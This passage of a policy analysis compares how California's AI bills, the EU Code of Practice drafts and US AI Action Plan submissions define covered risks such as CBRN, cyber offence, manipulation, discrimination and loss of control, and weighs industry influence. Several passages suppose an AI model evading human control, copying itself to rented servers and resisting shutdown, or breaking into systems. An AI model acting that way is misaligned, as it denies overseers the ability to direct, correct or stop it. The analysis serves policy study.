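As of early October 2026, OpenAI's request counts as refused, although drafters could still accept it. If they do, it will be hard to give OpenAI much of the credit, because legislators held a hearing on the attack before OpenAI published its request, and Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for compulsory disclosure. The attack would also have been a strong argument for a wider definition even if OpenAI had asked for nothing.

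OpenAI also endorsed four other California bills on 9 September, after the legislature had passed them. The descriptions in the table draw on Lehane.

| Bill | Main effect | Harms it concerns | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 | Sets up a system for approving organisations to assess AI risks | None by name | Signed 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Sets registration and independence rules for AI auditors | None by name | Signed 9 September |
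| AB 1864 | Requires gene-synthesis providers and makers of benchtop synthesis equipment to follow federal screening standards | Biological threats | Law unless Newsom vetoed it by 30 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires safeguards and audits for children's use of companion chatbots | Harms to young people | Signed 10 September |

SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with auditing rather than with which harms the law covers. Neither requires a developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would have to use that law's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, including their gaps. The July 2026 version of SB 813 also provided for higher, voluntary standards covering "reasonably foreseeable risks", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer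 Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). That phrase could include almost any harm, but the standards gave developers no new duty to assess one.

AB 1864 addresses biological risk by regulating the companies that supply DNA and the machines for making it. A would-be terrorist with a model's instructions for making a virus may still need to buy DNA, and screening gives the supplier a chance to refuse the order. The bill would not change which biological risks AI developers must assess under SB 53.

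The endorsements can't explain the wording of any of the four bills. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day OpenAI announced its support, and Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of the bills. Trade associations had opposed SB 813 when the Assembly committee considered it in July.

The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53. Anthropic, Google and Meta had therefore not made a similar request by then, although Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models.

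Anthropic had made a different request in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent testing of the most powerful models in an essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The tests would cover four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. Automated research would have been a new category, since SB 53 doesn't name it, but Amodei's list left out chemical and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 includes. He wanted the authorities to be able to block the release of models that failed the tests. That would have been a much heavier burden than OpenAI's notice rule, but it wouldn't have required a developer to tell Hugging Face about a break-in by one of its unreleased models.

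## Compulsory and optional risks in the drafts of the EU Code

The EU's legislators passed a broad definition of systemic risk and left the chairs of the Code of Practice to turn it into a list, whereas California's legislators wrote their own list of harms. Between the first draft and the final text, the chairs removed discrimination from the compulsory list and merged automated AI research into another category. They kept manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its own safety framework during the drafting.

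### From the Act's definition to a list

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

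The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a harm far below SB 53's threshold can qualify. It also names no particular danger, but Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, gives examples including harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group.

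The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. They must always include four "specified" risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a longer list of risks that their model could pose, examine the nature and sources of each, and keep those that are systemic.

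For each risk it identifies as systemic, a provider has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before releasing the model. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. A provider can avoid this work for a risk on its longer list by concluding that the risk isn't systemic, but it can't do that for the four specified risks.

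### The four versions

The table compares the texts. The first draft's wording comes from three law firms' summaries: DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general-purpose AI code*, Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* and an article by Gilbert + Tobin. The next two columns come from the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

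| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Listed: offensive cyber capabilities | Compulsory: enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Compulsory: same | Compulsory: same, including making attacks much easier or more damaging |
| CBRN | Listed: enabling weapons attacks | Compulsory: same | Compulsory: enabling attacks or accidents | Compulsory: same |
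| Loss of control | Listed: inability to control powerful autonomous models | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory, under the old name again | Compulsory: people can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed: large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Compulsory: large-scale manipulation that threatens rights or democratic values | Compulsory: distorting people's behaviour so that they make harmful decisions | Compulsory: distorting behaviour or beliefs |
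| Discrimination | Listed: large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory: same, if it comes from a model's tendencies | For "potential consideration" | Must consider, but not a specified risk |
| Privacy, accidents, democratic processes and others | Survey asked which risks to add | "Commit to considering" | For "potential consideration" | Must consider, but not specified risks |

The two categories closest to conventional weapons policy changed least. The cyber category is wider than SB 53's because it includes lowering the "barriers to entry" for attackers, which covers attacks a person carries out with a model's help. Companies subject to both regimes must therefore assess assisted attacks for Europe, even though California's definition excludes them.

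### Discrimination and fundamental rights

The second draft's discrimination category was narrower than its name suggests. It covered a model's own tendencies, with high-stakes automated decisions as an example, but the chairs left out intentional misuse. The category would have applied if hundreds of employers screened CVs with a model that tended to give lower scores to applicants with foreign names, but not if an employer had told the model to reject foreigners.

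In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", together with privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. They explained that they had focused the compulsory list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They called some of the risks left off that list serious, but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the EU's data protection regulation and its two main laws on large online platforms.

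Critics were only roughly right to call the moved risks optional. The third draft required signatories to select any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But it also described these as additional risks that providers "may choose to assess". A company and the AI Office could therefore each have cited the draft in a dispute over whether the company had to assess discrimination.

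The move also reduced what companies had to do about discrimination if they selected it as a risk. The second draft required companies to define "risk tiers", including a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, for every risk they identified. The third draft required these tiers only for the compulsory risks. The second draft had also asked companies to "treat" some risks as systemic but only to "consider" others, and MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* questioned what that distinction would mean in practice.

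The final text partly reversed the third draft's change. Risks to fundamental rights became one of five types of risk from which signatories must compile their longer list, and non-discrimination and privacy are among the examples that they "will draw upon". The chairs also added a source of risk, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A signatory must therefore consider discrimination, which the third draft arguably didn't require, but can still conclude that it isn't a systemic risk.

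That conclusion will often depend on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company might run the CV test on a small model from 2023 and find the same bias. It could then argue that the bias has nothing to do with its new model's advanced capabilities. This is close to the marginal risk argument in California, but compares the new model with older models instead of search engines. The reply is that employers didn't trust the 2023 model with hiring decisions and do trust the new one, so the advanced capabilities turn a familiar bias into a large-scale harm.

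The Act's wording partly supports each side. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, which would be strange if no risk to those rights could qualify. But manipulation can also threaten fundamental rights, so the phrase has a purpose even if ordinary discrimination never qualifies.

### What a model provider can foresee

The best argument for taking discrimination off the compulsory list is about what the provider of a model can know. It goes roughly like this:

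1. A provider sells a general model and doesn't control what its customers build with it.
2. Whether a use of the model violates someone's rights depends on the product, the local law and facts about the person affected.
3. So the customer is in a position to assess the violation, and the provider usually isn't.

If a bank uses a model to help decide who gets a mortgage, the model's provider may not know. The bank knows its applicants, its lending rules and its country's discrimination law, and other parts of the AI Act regulate the systems that businesses build for such purposes.

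The chairs had some sympathy for this concern early on. In the second draft, they said that one consideration in choosing risks was whether a provider could meaningfully assess them. But the same draft put discrimination on the compulsory list, so at the time they evidently thought providers could meaningfully assess it.

I think the step from the second premise to the conclusion is the weak one, because a provider can test for a general tendency even though it can't predict what a particular bank will decide.

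A provider could give the model thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. The second draft's category required little more than this, because it covered only the model's own tendencies. Providers can't predict particular cyberattacks either, but the Code still requires them to assess cyber offence.

A laboratory test of bias may reveal little about what happens at the bank, which might hide applicants' names or have staff review every refusal. A defender of the third draft could fairly make this point, but it is a reason to divide the work between the provider and the bank rather than to leave the provider out.

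5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) warned that a provider could refuse to give European companies information about an optional risk it hadn't selected. A bank using the model, for example, would then be responsible for preventing discrimination without knowing what the provider knew about the model. The letter also pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified, so none would check for discrimination if the provider had overlooked it.

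Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected on different grounds. In March 2025 a group including Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, complained to the Commission that the Code was narrowing a law the legislature had already agreed. The civil society letter cited a news report of the legislators' "great concern". The legislators' argument is strong where it relies on the Act's mention of fundamental rights, but it is weaker evidence of what the condition about high-impact capabilities means, because negotiators who accepted a compromise may have understood that condition differently.

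The final text, published about three months after these critics' letters, gave them part of what they wanted, but the chairs didn't say whose comments had persuaded them.

### Automated AI research

The first draft listed automated AI research as a separate item. Gilbert + Tobin described the concern as being that using models to do AI research could greatly speed up AI development and make it unpredictable. The second draft, published five weeks later, included automated AI research as an example of loss of human oversight instead.

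The chairs then narrowed the idea further. The second draft still mentioned models that could "greatly accelerate" research. The third referred to autonomous research that might produce new models with systemic risk before anyone had adequate safeguards for them. The final text mentions models "autonomously creating or improving" AI as one of several ways people might lose control.

The first draft listed automated AI research as a risk. For example, a company might use thousands of copies of a model to do a year's research in a month, while its staff read the results and decide what to train next. Under the final text, this is a specified risk only if people might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The company would still have to consider it when compiling its longer list of risks, because the capability to automate AI research remains among the Code's sources of systemic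 risk.

There is a reasonable case for the merger, because faster research isn't harmful in itself and the compulsory list already covers the risks of the resulting models escaping control or helping people build weapons. But very fast research could leave a company's safety staff and its regulators no time to test anything, even if every model followed instructions. It could also give a few people a great deal of power, and the final text includes concentration of power only among the examples for the longer list.

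The most likely explanation for the merger is in the second draft, where the chairs said they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves" and listed automated AI research as a capability. They didn't apply this principle strictly, since they still defined cyber offence partly by capabilities, but it would explain the merger even if no one had lobbied for it.

No developer is on record as asking for the merger, and some keep the category separate. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks AI self-improvement as a separate risk, and Anthropic's chief executive listed automated research separately when he called for independent testing in 2026.

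### Harmful manipulation

Every draft included manipulation, but its meaning changed. The second draft gave large-scale election interference as an example and included distortions of public discourse and knowledge. The third covered distorting someone's behaviour so that they made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The final text covers distorting "human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

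The difference matters if a model convinces two million people that an election was rigged, and none of them acts on it. The third draft probably wouldn't have covered this, because nobody made a different decision, but the final text does because it includes beliefs. The final text also says that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes, which the third draft mentioned only among the optional risks.

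The final text is also narrower because the chairs removed a guide that was in the third draft. Under that guide, the manipulation risk existed unless a company could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that its model enabled certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that the AI Act prohibits. Hardly any company with a capable chatbot could rule that out. The removal makes less practical difference than it might seem, because signatories have to assess manipulation whether or not they think their model poses the risk.

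OpenAI and Google DeepMind treated manipulation differently in their own safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares those frameworks with the Code, dates OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework to 15 April 2025 and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to 22 September 2025. OpenAI's earlier framework tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the April version and said it would address it through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which it sets thresholds.

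The two companies were partly answering different questions. OpenAI had decided to track only risks that met certain criteria, including that the harm be severe and either sudden or irreversible. A propaganda campaign fits those criteria badly because it usually works slowly and its effects are hard to measure. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This threshold is fairly close to the Code's final wording, though it seems to require more harm than the Code does.

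The dates make it unlikely that the Code's category came from either framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion five weeks after the third draft had made manipulation compulsory for the second time. There is no public evidence that OpenAI also asked the chairs to drop the category, and they kept it. Google DeepMind added its category about ten weeks after the final Code came out, under the same name, "harmful manipulation". The Code may well have influenced the company, which had by then agreed to assess that risk.

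### What developers asked for

The large developers' public comments on the Code were mostly about issues other than which risks it should cover. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, raised concerns about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. CCIA's European office had objected to the third draft's copyright rules and external risk assessments.

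Meta's objections were broader. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, called the Code's requirements unworkable in February 2025. In July he said Meta wouldn't sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Those measures could include the risk list, but he didn't name a risk he wanted removed. Meta's own framework concentrated on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so signing would have committed it to assessing loss of control and manipulation as well.

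Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in July 2025 only that the company would probably sign the Code. OpenAI said it intended to sign and didn't ask for a different list. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, joined other European executives that month in asking for a two-year pause in some of the Act's main obligations. A pause would have delayed the assessment of every risk equally, without changing which risks the rules covered.

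A company that disliked outside testing had a reason to want fewer compulsory risks, because outside evaluators normally have to examine each systemic risk. But it could also have asked for less testing without changing the list of compulsory risks, and the published complaints were mostly requests of that kind.

Hugging Face was the clearest exception, because it objected to the list of risks itself. In *EU AI Act*, a blog post summarising its comments on the first draft, the company complained of an "over-representation of remote and speculative risks" and said that the chairs had followed definitions put forward by some large developers. It thought this excluded smaller organisations and was unlikely to prevent harm effectively.

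The chairs did nearly the opposite. In the third draft they kept loss of control on the list and removed discrimination, which can occur without any future breakthrough. Hugging Face's request therefore counts as refused. The request also shows that "industry" was not a single party, since Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, was accusing larger developers of having shaped the list.

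The second draft provides some support for that accusation. The chairs said they had considered "established practice" when choosing risks, including whether some providers' existing work had shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed. Large developers had published most of the early tests for weapons, hacking and autonomy, so this criterion favoured the risks they already studied and allowed them to influence the list without asking for anything. It doesn't fully explain the choice of risks, though, because researchers had also been measuring bias in models for years.

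### Access to the drafters

Many people could take part in drafting the Code, but not on equal terms. According to the opening statement that the European Commission published with the third draft, the chairs received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Office collected comments on the first draft through a survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and promised to keep the answers confidential. The survey allowed 500 characters for each answer about the risk list and 2,000 for each answer about copyright, although respondents could also upload documents. It asked which risks the chairs should add, but anyone who wanted to remove one had to say so in the general boxes.

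Access to the workshops was also unequal. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (11 March 2025) announced dedicated workshops for providers and for member states. It said only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society groups and downstream companies to extra workshops in that final round.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, argued in April 2025 that this arrangement had given big technology companies privileged access and had weakened the Code. The claim about access is well founded, since the Commission's own announcements describe the separate workshops. They had a legitimate purpose, because providers knew how they tested their models and would have to carry out the Code's measures. But the workshops also let providers argue with the chairs in a small group, which most other participants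 couldn't do until late in the process, if at all.

The claim that access weakened the text is an inference. For the risk list, it would be much stronger if workshop minutes showed that a provider asked the chairs to remove discrimination from the list before they did so. The third draft credits stakeholder feedback for some changes, such as restoring the name "loss of control" and limiting risk tiers to the compulsory risks. It cites other laws, not feedback, as the reason for moving discrimination.

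The timing doesn't settle whether the providers persuaded the chairs. Provider workshops had already begun by the second draft, which kept discrimination on the compulsory list. That might suggest that the providers failed. But the chairs said they had little time between receiving comments and publishing that draft, so they may have acted in March on earlier requests.

The chairs' own opinions are a good alternative explanation. In a statement reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They wanted the Commission to interpret the systemic risk obligations as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". That view gave them a reason to take discrimination off the compulsory list even if nobody lobbied them. Providers may have helped to form the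 view, but the chairs don't explain how they arrived at it in the statement, which was published with the final Code.

The public evidence that developers influenced the compulsory list is therefore weaker than the evidence that industry influenced SB 53. In California, trade associations quoted particular phrases and the drafters deleted them. In the EU, there is no published request from a large developer to move discrimination, but the surveys were confidential, so the lack of one proves very little.

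### Who signed, and whether the list has changed

The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the risk list, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. This is further evidence that a company could accept the four specified risks even if it disliked the rest of the Code.

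Meta must comply with the Act, but it never promised to treat the four specified risks as systemic in every case, so it could try to persuade the AI Office that one of its models doesn't pose a particular risk. The AI Office had noticed this problem by the second draft, where it wrote that the definition had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that didn't sign, and that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. The chairs still kept the list in the final Code.

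No change to the four specified risks appears to have been published by early October 2026. The chairs had recommended regular reviews of the Code, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would be due in the summer of 2027. Until then, the AI Office can alert signatories to a new danger, which they must take into account when they compile their longer lists, but it can't make that danger a specified risk without an update to the Code.

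## National security risks in the submissions on the US AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan had no draft for commenters to amend, so a company could affect its scope only by choosing which dangers to present as the federal government's responsibility and what to ask the government to do about them. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave companies little guidance. The law firm Mintz (2025) described it as open-ended, with suggested topics including data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement.

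The administration had also made clear which answers it would welcome. The plan's purpose was to enhance American dominance in AI and keep unnecessary burdens off private companies, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the web page where a federal coordinating office posted the responses. Five days after the notice, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. A company worried about biased hiring software therefore had little reason to devote one of its dozen pages to the problem.

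### Which risks the submissions named

The table compares Anthropic (2025), OpenAI (2025), Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025). The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft appears only as a member of the Forum. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards.

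| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Biological weapons only; wants NIST to develop evaluations and a testing protocol | Yes; wants classified threat intelligence and tools for companies | Yes; wants the government to be able to evaluate models, and more research with national laboratories | Yes; wants voluntary testing by government experts, with testbeds at national laboratories |
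| Cyberattack | Yes; same request | Yes; same request | Yes; same request, plus more sharing of threat information | Yes; same request |
| Loss of control | Not by name; wants a study of "control over and security of highly agentic models" | No | No | No |
| Manipulation | No | Only by foreign models; wants checks for "malign influence" | Only AI-generated media; wants support for labelling standards | No |
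| Discrimination | No | No | No | No |
| Theft of model weights | Yes; wants intelligence sharing and new security standards | Yes; wants security requirements for data centres abroad | Not by name; wants research on data centre security | Not by name; works on securing models in general |

Anthropic discussed the narrowest range of weapons but gave the most evidence. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It had also tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made the malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic didn't think R1 knew enough to be a direct danger to national security. But it argued that a more capable model that was just as willing to answer would be, and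 that the government had to be able to identify such a model quickly.

The companies disagreed more about whether testing should be mandatory than about which risks to test for. OpenAI wanted to work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", and Google and the Forum also asked for voluntary evaluations. Anthropic thought that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the staff and computers to gather that evidence.

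Anthropic also gave the fullest argument about stolen weights. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to make it harder for Chinese companies to train the most powerful models. A thief who copies a trained model's weights doesn't need the chips to train it, so a single theft could undo much of what the export controls achieve. Anthropic's commercial interest in federal help to protect its most valuable property doesn't make the argument wrong.

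Theft of model weights matters much less to a company that gives its weights away. According to Platformer, Meta used most of its submission to defend open models, and warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies win the AI race. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models and the President to declare that training on public data is fair use. Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", so the two companies' requests could easily conflict. These accounts cover only Meta's main requests, so they can't show that it ignored any particular risk.

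### Silence and requests for exclusion

None of the four submissions contains a request to exclude a risk, such as manipulation, from federal testing. A "no" in the table means only that the submission doesn't mention the risk.

A risk's absence from a company's submission is poor evidence of what the company wanted. Google didn't ask the government to test for manipulation in March 2025, but in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its own safety framework. Google may have changed its mind over the summer, or it may have thought all along that manipulation was a problem for developers to handle or that the administration would react badly to the subject.

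More surprisingly, neither OpenAI nor Google mentioned that people might be unable to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI wrote that the world was approaching it, and Google cited progress towards it as a reason for new federal work on security.

Anthropic came closest, but its request is ambiguous. It wanted the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security might be needed for "highly agentic" models, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The request comes at the end of a list about protecting laboratories from thieves and spies, so "control" could mean keeping a model out of the wrong hands. But a thief would want any valuable model, so Anthropic would have had little reason to single out agentic ones unless it was also worried about what they might do by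 themselves.

When someone posted Anthropic's announcement of its submission on LessWrong, a commenter complained that the company should have admitted that AI could go badly wrong by accident, without anyone misusing it. The commenter wanted the government to consider changing what companies build, as seatbelts changed cars, and not just to test the finished product. The comment fairly describes what the submission lacks. Most of its security proposals assume an enemy, such as a terrorist using a chatbot or a foreign government trying to steal a model.

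Platformer's explanation, that Anthropic had described AI risks in terms of national security to get the administration to listen, is plausible. Platformer also reported that "safety" appeared only once in each of OpenAI's and Google's submissions, but OpenAI used the word at least three times, including in the name of a government institute. Even an accurate count would have been of little use, since Google could ask the government to test for CBRN risks without using the word.

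Google came closest to requesting an exclusion when it said that developers shouldn't "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer took this to mean that Google didn't want to be held responsible if someone made a pathogen with its Gemini model. Google was discussing how to divide legal duties between a model's developer and the businesses that use it, and it wanted each to be responsible for the steps it controls. But the sentence makes no exception for catastrophes, so Platformer's reading is reasonable. Even on that reading, Google was asking the government to limit who is held responsible for a biological attack, not to stop treating one as a risk. Anthropic had argued in California in 2024 that a developer with poor precautions should share the blame.

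### The case for a national security scope

A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone design a nuclear weapon has to ask the model difficult questions and recognise correct answers. Much of the knowledge this requires is classified, so the company's staff can't write a good test or mark the results, but a government weapons scientist can.

The Frontier Model Forum's main argument for federal testing was that the government has expertise and intelligence on CBRN and related issues that "does not exist outside of government". Google likewise thought federal evaluation was most valuable where the government had "unique expertise", and gave national security, CBRN and cybersecurity as examples.

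The argument is very good for nuclear weapons but weaker for biology and cybersecurity. Biologists publish much of what they know about dangerous pathogens, and a company can hire biologists, although intelligence agencies may know more about what terrorists have tried. In cybersecurity, Google and Microsoft employ large teams who deal with attacks on their products every day. The government knows things about foreign hackers that these companies don't, but it isn't the only organisation that could run a useful test.

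A second argument is that these harms are easier to measure than manipulation. A tester can run malware to see if it works, or ask a virologist whether a protocol contains a mistake that would make it fail. But testers can't rerun an election without a chatbot to find out whether it changed the result. A federal office that tested for manipulation would also have to decide which kinds of persuasion are illegitimate, and each new administration might decide differently.

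That is a sensible reason to start with weapons and cyberattacks, but a much weaker reason to consider only those risks. Researchers can measure some kinds of persuasion by randomly assigning people to talk to a model and later asking what they believe. Like tests of biological knowledge, which don't predict attacks, these experiments won't predict an election.

Google had another reason to want narrow tests. Under its "test once, run everywhere" proposal, a developer's home government would test a model once and other countries would accept the result. Governments might agree on what counts as helping someone make nerve gas, but they would be much less likely to accept each other's judgment on privacy or discrimination. Each extra category would therefore make the arrangement harder to negotiate.

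The main objection to a national security scope is that it leaves no regulator responsible for other large-scale harms. This objection is weaker for harms that existing law already covers, such as discrimination. A bank that rejects borrowers for their race breaks federal law whether or not it used a model, and regulators can take it to court. Google relied on this idea when it asked the government to regulate particular uses of AI through each sector's existing rules.

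Sector rules can still miss a bias that is small in any one place. If 10,000 employers use the same model and each rejects one or two extra applicants because of it, none is likely to notice, but someone who tested the model itself could. CDT (2025) proposed a wider federal agenda, including standards for measuring AI systems, controls on the government's use of AI, and regulation by existing agencies.

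Loss of control is the harder case because no agency is clearly responsible for it. If a model copied itself to rented servers and resisted attempts to shut it down, it wouldn't clearly be the job of a banking, health or employment regulator to respond. The Forum's argument doesn't help much here, since the people who know most about a model's behaviour usually work for its developer, not an intelligence agency. But a developer also has a strong commercial reason to believe its model is under control, which makes an outside check more useful.

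Officials could read "national security" broadly enough to cover a model that attacks computer networks without permission, whatever the reason for the attack. Whether they did would depend on who held office, because none of the submissions included a request to put loss of control on the list of risks.

### What the Action Plan contains

Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary of the July 2025 plan, has separate headings for national security risks, export controls and cybersecurity. The plan's section on evaluating frontier models covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and explosives. It assigns the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

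Two other passages affect which harms federal policy covers. In a section on biosecurity, the administration proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations.

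The table compares the plan with the four submissions.

| Proposal | Who asked for it | What the plan does | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluate frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | All four, though Anthropic named only biological weapons | Included, with explosives added | Accepted |
| Check foreign models for back doors and malign influence | OpenAI | Included | Accepted |
| Share threat intelligence through a body like those in critical infrastructure sectors | Anthropic | Creates one for AI threats, mainly to serve critical infrastructure | Partly accepted |
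| Help developers protect their models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Tells agencies to work with developers on security | Partly accepted |
| Study control over highly agentic models | Anthropic | Funds research on controlling and understanding AI, without this study | Partly accepted |
| Require testing if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | Not included | Refused |
| Have countries accept each other's model tests | Google | Not included | Refused |
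| Require DNA screening in federally funded research | None of the four | Included | – |
| Remove topics from NIST's framework | None of the four | Included | – |

Anthropic was pleased with the plan and wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. It still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development. Meta also got much of what it wanted on open models, its main subject. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), the plan supported open models for their "geostrategic value", even though some officials worried that China was benefiting from them.

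The instruction to NIST is the clearest case in this process of anyone removing harms from a federal text. The submissions don't explain it, since Google and the Forum both praised NIST's work and wanted more of it. The administration's politics are a much better explanation. On the day it released the plan, the administration also issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the order binds federal agencies in a way the plan doesn't.

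The NIST change would have a fairly small practical effect. The framework is voluntary, and civil rights law applies to a discriminatory employer whatever NIST writes. NIST could also delete the references to diversity and inclusion and still keep the framework's material on harmful bias. But a company that uses the framework as a checklist would no longer find misinformation on it.

Earlier policy explains the biosecurity passage just as well. In 2023, President Biden directed officials to develop a framework for screening DNA orders, and in May 2025 President Trump directed them to revise it. Developers may have supported screening in private, but the government didn't need them to suggest it.

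### How much influence the companies had

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also makes it hard to give the companies credit for the plan's main categories. Developers of certain powerful models had to report their safety tests to the government. The order described these models by three kinds of danger:

- making it much easier for people without expertise to create or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
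- evading human control through deception.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before he asked for comments, but officials already knew the list. A national security memorandum of October 2024 had also required the AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests for similar dangers. The plan's references to weapons and cyberattacks repeated the first two items on a list that predated the submissions by more than a year, so their overlap with the companies' submissions is almost no evidence that the companies influenced the plan.

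The third item, the evasion of human control, isn't on the plan's list of risks for which the government should evaluate models. OpenAI, Google and the Forum hadn't asked to keep it, but that may not be why it was dropped. The administration had scrapped the old order before any company made a submission, and Vance had mocked worries about safety a month before most of the submissions. The companies may have left out loss of control because they could see that the government wasn't interested.

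What happened to the AI Safety Institute is better evidence of influence. In March 2025 Platformer reported that the government was gutting it, so its survival wasn't the default. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve it. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it under the Commerce Department as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. The office would make voluntary arrangements with developers, compare American models with those of competitors, and check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence".

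In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced something very similar. He renamed the institute and made it the industry's primary point of contact in the government. Its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, comparing American and foreign systems, and checking foreign models for back doors and malign influence. The plan repeated much of this in July.

Any one of these matches would mean little, but together they are fairly specific, and they came three months after OpenAI wrote down the idea. They are weaker evidence than the phrases that California's drafters deleted from SB 53 after trade associations quoted them, because no official has said where the institute's design came from. R1's release in January had also worried many people in Washington about Chinese models, and somebody else may have proposed the same checks first. Still, Anthropic may deserve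 some credit for the institute's survival, and OpenAI probably deserves some for the form it took.

The lack of any acknowledgement in the plan doesn't count against this, because OpenAI, Google and CDT all stated in their submissions that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution".

The volume of comments can't settle the question either. IAPP analysed the published comments to compare public sentiment with the White House's priorities. That kind of comparison can help show whether the plan was popular with the people who commented. But a count gives a letter from Google the same weight as a letter from a student, and officials almost certainly did not weigh them equally.

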